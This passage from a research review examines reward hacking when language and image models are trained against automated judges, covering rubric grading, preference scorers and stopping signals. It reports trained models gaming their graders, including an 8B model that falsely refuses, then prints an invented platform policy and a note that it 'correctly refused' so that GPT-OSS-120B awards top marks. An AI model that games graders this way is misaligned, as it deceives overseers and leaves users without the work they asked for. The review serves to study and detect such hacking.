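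The researchers tested the trained models on four benchmarks not used in training, two in medicine and two in science. All eight scores rose, by 0.83 to 6.06 points, and all were higher than those of the models trained with the outside judge. Training on a benchmark's official rubric may partly teach a model what that benchmark rewards. The smallest gains are close to the variation between repeated evaluations, and the researchers repeated only the evaluation, not the training, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

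The 4B model trained first on HealthBench and then on ResearchQA. Its HealthBench score rose from 48.51 to 51.35 during the second stage.

### How far a hidden grader can settle the matter

These results are evidence that a model can improve by grading itself. The judge had the same knowledge as the starting model, yet a separate grader that it never saw also rated the responses as improved. This is probably because checking a response is often easier than writing one. He and colleagues found that a model that checked its own solutions to arithmetic puzzles also kept improving, although one base model succeeded with only one of two wordings of the checking instructions.

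The hidden grader is also a language model, though, and the trained models may partly have learned to write answers that both judges score highly. Two of the unseen benchmarks are multiple-choice and can be scored without a language model. The models gained 0.92 and 1.48 points on the medical one and 6.06 and 2.02 on the scientific one. These gains are smaller but harder to attribute to style.

Keeping the judge and the rubric writer frozen seems to matter. The 4B model's HealthBench score fell from 49.83 to 43.22 when the judge was also trained, and to 43.82 when the rubric writer was. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns of feedback loops and drifting criteria when the rubric and model change together. But in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), a model trained partly on its own evaluations became as useful a judge of its own attempts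 as a much stronger outside model. If a provider repeated SERPO for one user, starting each time from the latest version, the frozen judge in each new run would be a model that earlier runs had already changed.

The prompts also came from benchmarks rather than from one person, and SERPO's loop uses no other information about the user. Two people who sent identical prompts would get the same training, even if their tastes differed. Official rubrics for health questions describe what experts broadly want, which the starting model may already know. The experiments don't address whether it also knows what a particular customer wants from a letter.

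The paper does measure one side effect, longer responses. After SERPO, the 4B model's responses were 1.38 times as long as before. With a fixed rubric, they were 2.29 times as long and scored lower on HealthBench, so refreshing the criteria limited the increase in length but didn't prevent it.

### Calibration and safety

A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Wang and colleagues use the word "calibration" only for rescaling scores, and they report no test of their models' confidence. *TTCL* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of reward can make a large difference to calibration. Zhang, Peng and colleagues trained models to report a confidence equal to the share of rollouts that gave the same answer. On one set of factual questions, this reduced the average gap between an 8-billion-parameter model's confidence and its accuracy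 from 0.87 to 0.19. When they instead treated the majority answer as correct, the gap was still 0.75. SERPO discourages an overconfident tone only if a criterion happens to call for caution.

HealthBench grades whether medical advice is safe, but Wang and colleagues report no separate safety test, such as whether the trained models still refuse harmful requests. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, ran such tests on five small models trained by majority vote. Training on mathematics alone usually had little effect on safety. When the training data also contained requests that a model should refuse, training tended to amplify the model's existing behavior, whether safe or unsafe, and the models improved less at mathematics.

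The amplification mostly favored refusals. Harmful compliance fell in 13 of 15 combinations of model and request set and rose in one. One model went from complying with 74% of a set to complying with none, a reversal of its original tendency. Khattar and colleagues point out that refusals win votes because they tend to end in the same words, while harmful answers vary. SERPO doesn't count matching words, so refusals would probably lose that accidental advantage.

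Adding 50 harmless instruction-following prompts to the mathematics problems raised harmful compliance in all five models by 2 to 16 points, from 4% to 20% in the worst case. Khattar and colleagues suggest that rewarding a model for following instructions makes it more willing to follow harmful ones. They used no KL penalty, and SERPO used a weak one, with a coefficient of 0.001. A user's everyday requests resemble those 50 prompts more than they resemble mathematics problems, so training on them could weaken a model's refusals even if the user never asked for anything harmful.

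## Image generators optimized for one prompt or one person's taste

A text-to-image model turns a written prompt into a picture. People can often see at a glance that a picture has gone wrong, so reward hacking is easier to observe in pictures than in a letter or medical advice. The closest case to per-user optimization is RATTPO, a system that fits pictures to one person's predicted taste without changing the generator's weights. The clearest evidence of reward hacking comes from experiments that do change the weights, but they optimize for a general-purpose judge's score rather than one person's taste.

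### Four ways to raise a picture's score

Most of these generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the prompt, until a picture remains. The picture depends on the prompt, the starting noise and the model's weights, so a program can raise the judge's score by changing any of them.

| Method | What the program changes | What lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
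| Prompt optimization | The wording of the prompt | The new wording, if someone saves it |
| Noise optimization | The starting noise | Only the picture |
| Prompt-specific adapters | Temporary weights written by a second network | The second network, which serves every prompt |
| Fine-tuning | The generator's own weights | The new weights, for every later prompt |

Noise optimization treats the starting noise as a long list of adjustable numbers. The program calculates how a small change in each number would affect the judge's score, shifts them all in the direction that raises the score, generates the picture again and repeats. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that this takes about five minutes per picture, compared with two or three seconds for an ordinary one.

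*HyperAlign* (Xie, Guo and Gong, 2026) avoids the wait by training a network that reads the prompt and the half-finished picture and writes a LoRA adapter for the frozen generator. With a small generator, a picture takes three to five seconds. Each adapter is discarded after use, but the network that writes them was trained on a judge's scores, and anything it learned about the judge's weaknesses can affect every later picture.

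### What the judges measure

Preference predictors such as HPS, PickScore and ImageReward learn from people's choices between pictures. Alignment scorers check whether a picture matches its prompt. CLIP does this by comparing numerical representations of the two, while other scorers have a language model answer questions about the picture. Object detectors such as Grounding DINO check for the things named in the prompt. Aesthetic Score, a widely used predictor, rates how attractive a picture is regardless of the prompt.

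Training on one of these judges can lower the scores that others give. When Xie, Guo and Gong trained their network on HPS alone, the generator's HPS score rose from 0.250 to 0.313, but its CLIP score fell from 0.275 to 0.250. When they also trained the network on pictures that people had preferred, HPS reached only 0.296, but CLIP rose to 0.285.

These judges also give a picture the same score for every user. For *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026), Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues collected about 70,000 ratings of generated pictures from some 200 people. In 64.3% of cases, the best general judge, a newer version of HPS, correctly predicted which of two pictures a new user would rate higher. Aesthetic Score was right in 51.1% of cases, close to guessing. A judge that also received the person's demographic details and a few of their ratings reached 66.3%.

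Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, had more success with people's past choices between pairs of pictures. A shared network scores each picture on 50 visual dimensions, and each user gets a list of 50 weights, λ. The probability that the user prefers picture A to picture B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ·Δs))

where Δs is the difference between the two pictures' scores. Suppose there were only two dimensions, muted color and fine detail, and a user's weights were 2 and −1. If A scores 0.6 higher on muted color and 0.2 higher on detail, λ·Δs is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0, and the user should prefer A with probability 0.73. Across 631 real users, the fitted weights predicted about 77% of choices that the program had not seen. In one group of users the figure was 77.1%, compared with 69.3% when everyone had the same weights. Noise optimization with these personal judges produced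 pictures that beat the ordinary generator's in 63.0% of comparisons. Still, a judge that gets almost one choice in four wrong leaves an optimizer many mistakes to exploit.

### How RATTPO rewrites a prompt

Kim, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards*, designed RATTPO for judges that nobody can describe in advance, such as the taste of a future user. The program sees only the judge's scores. It looks for the wording p that maximizes

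J(p; p₀) = (1/n) Σ R(G(p, εᵢ), p₀)

where p₀ is the user's original prompt, G the generator, R the judge, and ε₁ to εₙ are fixed samples of starting noise. R measures each picture against the original prompt, so a rewrite can't gain by changing the subject and depicting the new one well.

1. A language model writes eight paraphrases of the prompt. The generator makes ten pictures from each, and their average score becomes the score of that wording.
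2. The language model reads up to 16 of the best and 16 of the worst wordings so far and writes four hypotheses about what the judge rewards. Each hypothesis names something to specify, such as the lighting, but leaves the details open.
3. For each hypothesis, the language model writes two new prompts, with the eight best wordings as examples. The generator and judge score them as before.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has completed 20 rounds, counting the paraphrases as the first, and returns the wording with the highest score.

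This adds up to 160 wordings and 1,600 pictures for a single prompt. In one example, a plain request for a car on a road became a request for a classic cream-colored car in a sunlit Mediterranean landscape with olive trees and lavender. The user can read the new wording and reject it, so prompt optimization is also useful for auditing.

### Ten people and ten prompts

For the per-user test, Kim and colleagues took ten people from Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of choices between generated pictures. The judge was ViPer, a model that estimates how likely a person is to like a picture. For each person, ViPer received eight pairs of pictures, each containing one the person had preferred and one they had not. RATTPO optimized the same ten prompts separately for each person, making 100 combinations, and the researchers scored the results on ten noise samples not used in the search.

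The average ViPer score rose from 0.497 to 0.694. The researchers then scored each person's pictures with the other nine people's judges.

| Method | Gain for the intended user | Average gain for the other nine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrase and keep the best | +0.096 | +0.024 |
| Same search without hypotheses | +0.124 | +0.023 |
| RATTPO | +0.197 | +0.021 |

RATTPO's extra gain is therefore specific to the intended user's judge. If RATTPO had simply learned to write better prompts, it should also have raised the other nine scores more than the simpler methods did. But the ten people never saw the pictures, and a rewritten prompt that exploited a quirk in how ViPer uses those eight pairs would produce the same pattern of scores. So the experiment shows that RATTPO can fit a personal judge, but it doesn't show that RATTPO can satisfy the person.

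Tests with other judges suggest that much of such a gain can be real. When the reward came from a language model's answers to questions about each picture, the score rose by 0.175. When a different language model answered the same questions, the score rose by 0.131, about three quarters as much. Kim and colleagues report no similar check with a second judge for ViPer.

They also had a language model compare original and rewritten prompts for two of the general judges, and it found no changes of meaning in RATTPO's rewrites. But it was instructed not to count compatible additions, so the olive trees and lavender would pass. Such additions are personalization drift only if the user minds them. The personal experiment also had less protection against larger changes. As the paper describes it, ViPer takes the picture and the person's examples as input but not the prompt, so only an instruction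 to the language model kept the subject from changing.

### Noise optimization and MIRA

A noise search leaves no rewritten text to inspect, but its failures can be obvious. Zhai and colleagues used an existing method, Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), to raise the Aesthetic Score of a picture of a fly. The resulting picture scored highly but contained no fly. When the reward was darkness, DNO produced almost black pictures, one of which lacked the white cat named in the prompt.

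DNO already limits changes to the noise, but a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different picture. MIRA therefore penalizes changes in the pictures themselves. It minimizes

L = −r + β · D

where r is the judge's score, β sets the strength of the penalty, and D estimates the KL divergence between the pictures that the new noise tends to produce and those that the original noise would have produced. This is the same idea as the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, applied to one picture while the weights stay fixed.

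On 45 animal prompts, MIRA's pictures stayed closer to the original generator's than DNO's did, scoring 0.063 on one distance measure compared with 0.281. They also matched the prompts better, with a CLIP score of 25.96 compared with 22.96. In a study, 100 participants preferred MIRA's pictures to DNO's 80.3% of the time. With a stronger generator and HPS as the reward, MIRA's pictures were preferred 55.8% of the time.

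MIRA gives up most of the increase in reward to achieve this. The average Aesthetic Score was 5.37 before optimization, 9.04 with DNO and 5.65 with MIRA, so MIRA's gain was about 8% of DNO's. Best-of-n search over 50 pictures reached about 6.1 in a third of the time. The reference judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, preferred MIRA to best-of-n in 62% of comparisons on the animal prompts, but in only 53% when both had the same computing time.

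### What goes wrong when the weights change

Fine-tuning carries such faults over to later prompts. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro, a model that both interprets and generates pictures, for about 3,000 steps. Each run used one of four rewards: HPS, Grounding DINO, HPS and Grounding DINO together, or a language model fine-tuned to check whether a picture matches its prompt.

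Training on HPS produced images with glaring colors and vivid backgrounds. Training on Grounding DINO or the prompt checker produced simple scenes built around the objects named in the prompt, with less variety and realism. All four rewards led to structural faults such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. Scores from other judges reflected part of the damage. Training on HPS raised Aesthetic Score but lowered the scores for matching the prompt, while training on either of the prompt-matching judges lowered HPS and Aesthetic Score. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO made the scores steadier but didn't remove the faults.

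To find out why, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of pictures, each with one that people had marked as free of such faults and one they had marked as faulty. HPS gave the clean picture the higher score in 108 pairs, barely more than half. Aesthetic Score did so in only 84. Grounding DINO gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, since a duplicated arm doesn't stop it from detecting a person.

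Their remedy, ArtifactReward, asks a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters whether a picture contains unrealistic faults and uses the probability of "no" as an additional reward. A program refined the wording of the question on about 200 labeled examples. ArtifactReward preferred the clean picture in 161 of the 202 pairs, although this may flatter it if the question was tuned on some of the same pictures. GPT-4o then rated pictures from the trained models:

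| Reward in training | Realism, 1B model | Attractiveness, 1B model | Realism, 7B model | Attractiveness, 7B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

ArtifactReward made both models' pictures more realistic and somewhat less attractive. The results for HPS alone are harder to interpret. After training, GPT-4o rated the larger model's pictures as less realistic, as expected, but rated the smaller model's as more realistic despite the distortions. Either the smaller model improved in other ways that mattered more, or GPT-4o also overlooks some of the faults. It's unclear which, because people labeled only the test pairs and didn't rate the trained models' pictures. ArtifactReward also makes mistakes, and preferred the faulty picture in 39 pairs.

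### A different limit for every prompt

Even with a good judge, training can cause problems if it pushes every prompt toward the same score. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, generated 50 pictures for each of 20 prompts and found that the highest scores differed between prompts.

Suppose the judge would give the best faithful picture of a fruit bowl 0.95 and the best faithful picture of an empty parking lot 0.80, and training on each prompt continues until its pictures score 0.90. Training on the fruit bowl would stop before the pictures were as good as they could be. Training on the parking lot could reach 0.90 only by exploiting the judge's mistakes, perhaps by adding a spectacular sunset. Stopping after a fixed number of steps has the same weakness, because some prompts reach their limit sooner than others. A provider that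 chose its stopping point based on typical customers' prompts could therefore over-optimize the model of someone who mostly wants pictures of parking lots.

Ba and colleagues estimate a separate limit on the judges' scores for each prompt. Before training, the generator makes 50 pictures per prompt, and the program keeps those that no other picture beats across all the judges at once. The generator first trains to match the scores of these pictures. If a vision-language model detects signs of hacking, the program drops the judge responsible, returns to an earlier copy of the weights and continues with the more reliable judges. Ten people compared pictures for 300 prompts. They preferred the trained generator's pictures to those it made before this training 76.3% of the time, and to those of a model trained on a weighted sum of four judges 79.6% of the time. The limits are estimated from the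 judges' scores, so a judge's mistake can still raise the target.

The same experiments show that the average score can rise while some pictures get worse. Training on CLIP alone raised the average CLIP score from 0.337 to 0.355, but 9.1% of the pictures scored worse than the original generator's on all four judges, including CLIP. With prompt-specific limits, the share was 2.4%.

### What a user can and can't see

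*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) distinguishes two results of over-optimization. In "semantic collapse", a picture loses content it should show, as with the missing fly. A user who looks at the picture will usually notice. In "diversity collapse", different pictures for the same prompt become alike. Each may look excellent, and a user who generates only one or two can't know what else the original model would have produced.

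Xie, Guo and Gong measured this by generating 50 pictures for each prompt and comparing them. The average similarity was 0.746 for the original generator and 0.839 after fine-tuning with MixGRPO, a variant of GRPO for image generators. Some fine-tuned models produced nearly the same face each time. With HyperAlign's temporary adapters the similarity was 0.751, so optimizing for a judge need not reduce variety much. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) reports that rewarding variety during fine-tuning increased it by 4% to 81% at the same level of task performance.

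A model fitted to one person is meant to lose some variety. Someone who likes muted colors should get fewer bright pictures, but may not want the same face in every portrait. If the provider later updates the personal judge from that user's choices, the user will be choosing among pictures that are already alike, so the provider will learn little about what has disappeared. The provider can detect the loss by comparing many pictures per prompt from the original and customized models, but a customer with access only to the customized model can't.

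## What models learn when a language model grades them

Two controlled experiments from 2026 measured how text-generating models change when another language model grades them. Both used large public collections of prompts rather than one person's prompts, but an automated judge supplied all of the reward, as it would in per-user optimization.

The first comes from the data company Scale AI. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated two ways a rubric-based reward can fail. The judge may apply the rubric wrongly, or the rubric may leave out part of what makes an answer good.

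### From criteria to a reward

Each prompt has its own rubric. The judge marks every criterion k as met (gₖ = 1) or not met (gₖ = 0), and the reward is

R = (Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ)) / Σ |wₖ|

The first sum covers criteria with positive weights, which describe merits, and the second covers those with negative weights, which describe faults. A response earns points for each merit it has and each fault it avoids, so R lies between 0 and 1.

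Suppose a user who takes a blood thinner asks which painkiller is safe. The model warns that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding but doesn't explain why. It suggests acetaminophen instead and states a daily limit.

| Criterion | Weight | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warns that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding and explains why | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Suggests acetaminophen and gives a daily limit | 3 | 1 | 1 |
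| Tells the user to stop taking the blood thinner | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward | | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The strict judge's reward is (0 + 3 + 2)/10 and the lenient judge's is (5 + 3 + 2)/10. Under the lenient judge, a response that includes the explanation can't score any higher, so training gives the model no reason to include it. (All the weights in Scale AI's own training data were positive. A fault counted only if someone had written a criterion about avoiding it.)

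### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO with a small KL penalty to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, which is cheap, and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. A reference panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses against the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

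Before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both fields. During training, the weak judge's scores rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then leveled off. The strong judge's scores stayed close to the panel's.

To find out how much of the apparent progress was hacking, the researchers defined an exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they compared the model's responses to 300 test prompts with its responses at the previous check. Let N be 1 if the training judge credits a criterion now but didn't last time, and let J be 1 if all three panel members reject it. The exploitation rate is

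E = Σ wNJ / Σ wN

If the judge newly credits criteria with a total weight of 20, and the panel unanimously rejects criteria that make up 8 of those 20, the rate is 40%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, almost two thirds of the newly credited weight was for things that no panel member found in the response. The starting rates partly reflect the judge's ordinary mistakes, so the rise is better evidence of hacking than the level. Under the weak judge, the rates for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the larger models earned higher scores from the panel.

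The panel also makes mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts on 200 other prompts, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that weights passes and fails equally. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so by the experts' standard it was as accurate as the panel, and some of the "exploitation" under the strong judge may be the panel's error. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. The two judges differed by four to six points on ordinary responses, but the amount of hacking under them differed greatly. A provider that compared them only on ordinary responses could easily conclude that the cheap one was good enough.

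HealthBench, which neither the training judges nor the panel graded, shows a milder version of the overoptimization curve. When trained with the weak judge, the medical model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. It lost about a fifth of the gain according to the paper's scores, though the paper's text says a quarter. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. The hacked model still finished well above its starting score, which is one reason this kind of hacking could go unnoticed.

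### What the judges wrongly accepted

Across the four runs, the researchers collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described the logical mistake in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types.

In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted a response that met only some of them, as the lenient judge did with the ibuprofen warning. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the response only implied, for example when it gave a recommendation without the reason the criterion required. In the remaining 29.4%, the response mentioned a related idea or the general topic instead of the specific claim.

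GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. Rubrics whose criteria each ask for one thing should reduce the first type but would do little about the other two. Personal preferences often combine several requirements. If a user wants letters that are "warm but brief", a judge that accepts half of a compound criterion will pass a warm letter of any length.

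### When the rubric is the problem

The panel of three models also compared responses without a rubric. Its members saw a response from the starting model and one from the trained model, rated both from 1 to 7 on several qualities, and gave an overall rating. For the medical model trained with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model's response on 78.4% when it didn't.

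| Quality | Starting model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average response had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to how the rubrics were weighted. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Adding material was the easiest way to gain points, but each added claim could also be wrong.

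The size of the reversal depends partly on how the researchers worded the comparison. They told the panel to score a response that lists many items with several errors lower than a shorter, fully accurate one. This is reasonable, but it counts against long responses. On HealthBench prompts, whose rubrics give avoidance 22.5% of the weight, the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. The evidence for the explanation is correlational, since nobody retrained the model with rebalanced rubrics.

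The overall rating fell less under the strong judge, by 0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 under the weak judge. But the starting model won the rubric-free comparison in all four runs. A rubric for one person would probably have the same imbalance, because people can list what they want in a letter much more easily than they can list every way it could annoy them.

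### A warning from the model's own probabilities

Calling three frontier models for every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs only the model under training and the rubric. They put the rubric into the model's prompt and sample ten responses to each test prompt. They then calculate how probable the same model finds those responses with the rubric and without it:

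Δ = average of [log p(response | prompt) − log p(response | prompt, rubric)]

where each log-probability is an average per token. Suppose the responses have an average log-probability of −0.80 with the rubric and −1.10 without it. The gap is −0.30. If training brings the second figure to −0.95, the gap narrows to −0.15, which means that the model now answers more as it would if it could see the rubric. When a model is learning only to exploit the judge, the gap should stop narrowing.

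The gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97 in each of the four runs. Two quantities that both rise early in training will correlate anyway, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest reward. The weak judge's own score kept rising almost to the end, so it gave no indication of when to stop. In the runs with three sizes of model, stopping where the gap was narrowest lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping where the training judge's score was highest. The gap therefore works as a signal for when to stop, though stopping late reduced the panel's reward only slightly.

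The gap can't reveal a bad rubric because it uses rubric-following behavior as the target. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end, even though the panel preferred the starting model's responses when judging without the rubric.

In the same experiment, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 in medicine when the model had the rubric in its prompt. Without the rubric there, training with the weak judge never raised the score above 0.38. Much of this difference probably arises because the criteria contain answers. About half of the rubric weight was for stating a specific fact, and a model that has just read the fact can repeat it. A style preference doesn't give away an answer this way, but it is just as easy to put in a prompt.

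### Judges that reason, and an invented policy

GPT-OSS-120B was the strong training judge in Scale AI's study. It was also the reference judge in the second experiment, by researchers at Meta and Yale, in which an 8-billion-parameter model learned to fool it.

Liu and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues. They had GPT-OSS-120B score about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, then used the scores to train smaller judges. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others, called reasoning judges, wrote out an analysis first. Liu and colleagues then trained language models against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps and had GPT-OSS-120B grade the results.

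Models trained with non-reasoning judges hacked them in the familiar way. Most eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while the reference score rose and then fell steeply. Increasing the judge's size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. A KL penalty, tested at four strengths from 0.001 to 0.1, didn't prevent it either. The researchers also gave the largest judge a rubric for each prompt, written by the reference judge. This raised its agreement with the reference judge from 87.8 to 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect, but models trained with this judge still hacked it.

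Reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to solve the problem. The reference score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then climbed quickly and stayed high. Liu and colleagues found out why only when they read the outputs.

In the main example, a user asks for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The trained model, which started as Llama-3.1-8B, replies that platform policy forbids it to write text. It then prints a line marking the end of the response, a note that the response "correctly refused the task", and an invented policy banning essays, word counts and questions about habits. The grader, GPT-OSS-120B, treats the policy as real in its written reasoning, finds no adversarial content and awards a 9. The researchers inspected 100 outputs and found the strategy throughout.

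The judge already had instructions to treat outputs crafted to win a high score as very poor. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to describe this particular trick, but the reference judge still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. The Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compare a model's responses with those of a fixed opponent. The trained Llama model won 89.6% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, which put it above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard technical prompts. A second Llama model, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts. Its outputs added requirements to the user's request. Its own response met them and the opponent's didn't,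 and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's own words.

### Why a second judge can miss the same thing

The reasoning judges had first been trained to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues skipped that stage, the 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the reference judge almost as well (85.1 instead of 85.9), but the models trained with it showed ordinary reward hacking, and their reference scores fell. They conclude that access to the reference judge's reasoning makes a training judge effective. A less encouraging possibility is that a judge that copies another's reasoning also copies its mistakes, so an output that fools the copy is likely to fool the original. Copying can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4.1 was also fooled even though no judge had been trained on its reasoning.

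A judge's agreement with the reference judge on ordinary responses did not predict whether models trained with it would learn to fool the reference. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the reference more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but only models trained with the reasoning judge learned to fool the reference.

Suppose two judges each miss 10% of the tricks a model might try. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of the tricks get past both, but if they miss the same tricks, 10% still do. Training pushes the model toward tricks the first judge misses, so the value of a second judge depends on how many of those it also misses. A panel of judges from three companies is better protection than a single judge, but models from different developers may still make the same mistakes.

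A user who asked for an essay and got a refusal would notice and complain, and the complaint would lead OpenClaw-RL's judge to vote −1. SERPO gets no reactions from the user, so it lacks this safeguard.

### A judge with the answer key

An accident reported in April 2026 shows that giving the judge the correct answer may not be enough to make its grades reliable. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes 16 training runs, combining four models with four mixtures of rewards. In one run, a 4-billion-parameter model trained only on HotpotQA, a collection of factual questions. GPT-4o compared each response with the correct answer and gave a reward of 1 or 0. After about 400 steps, the model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of questions not used in training, jumped from about 5% to about 95%.

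The model had learned no new facts. At the end of training, Su searched its responses to a fixed sample of 150 questions for the correct answers. GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the responses correct, but only 6.7% contained the answer, compared with 8.0% for the starting model. The post doesn't explain why GPT-4o marked so few of these responses correct when the training curve reached 95%. Grading the same responses five more times gave an average of 33.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, so the error was consistent.

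The formatting had changed to include headings, bold text, bullet points and sections labeled "Key context". When Su had GPT-4o add this kind of structure to the starting model's responses, their judged accuracy rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. The post doesn't report whether GPT-4o also corrected any answers, so formatting may account for less than the full 12-point increase.

Searching for the right words exposed an error that running the judge five times could not, and Liu and colleagues found their error by reading outputs. A letter written to suit one person's taste has no correct string to search for, but someone could still read a few dozen of the highest-scoring outputs.

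Su replaced the long grading instructions with a five-line prompt and saw no further hacking in many later runs. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because only one of the original 16 runs had gone wrong. If each run had a one-in-16 chance of failing, 20 runs in a row would succeed by luck more than a quarter of the time.

### When training finds a weakness

Models can take much longer to exploit some of a judge's weaknesses than others. Wang, Hao and colleagues studied this timing by planting known biases in a judge. Their system, CHERRL, adds 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever a response has a chosen feature: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction-following prompts and on HealthBench, with one planted bias in each run. The model began exploiting the bias in six of the eight runs, starting between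 step 68 and step 478.

Hacking tended to start earlier when the feature that earned the bonus already accompanied good answers. The researchers measured this over the first 60 steps, before any hacking, with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a successful response has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. If half of the successful responses have it (odds of 1) and a third of the unsuccessful ones do (odds of 0.5), the ratio is 2. On the instruction-following prompts, particular words had a ratio of 1.09 and hacking began at step 116, while self-praise had a ratio of 0.53 and hacking began at step 478. There were only six runs, but the mechanism is plausible. When a feature accompanies good answers, ordinary rewards make it more common, and the model then earns the bonus more often.

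If the same holds for personal models, the point at which they start exploiting a shared judge's weaknesses will vary between customers. Suppose the judge overvalues warm phrases. A model trained for a customer who wants warm letters can learn to exploit that weakness early, while one trained for a customer who wants terse letters may never discover it.

The experiments with planted biases also show that a second judge can miss the damage. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without any bonus. On Arena-Hard, which uses a language model to compare responses, the self-praising model scored higher, at 10.5 compared with 8.5. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the style it learned by exploiting the bonus happens to match that judge's preferences.

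### Dropping criteria at random

If a rubric stays the same throughout training, a shortcut that satisfies one criterion earns its reward at every step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, remove a random share of the criteria at each step, so that no shortcut pays every time. With mₖ equal to 1 for the criteria that remain and 0 for the others, and gₖ the judge's verdict as before, the reward is

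R = Σ mₖwₖgₖ / Σ mₖwₖ

All rollouts for a prompt share the same selection of criteria, because otherwise GRPO might compare one letter's score for warmth with another's score for brevity. Each selection keeps at least three criteria, and testing uses the full rubric. The judge grades every criterion anyway, so the method adds no judge calls.

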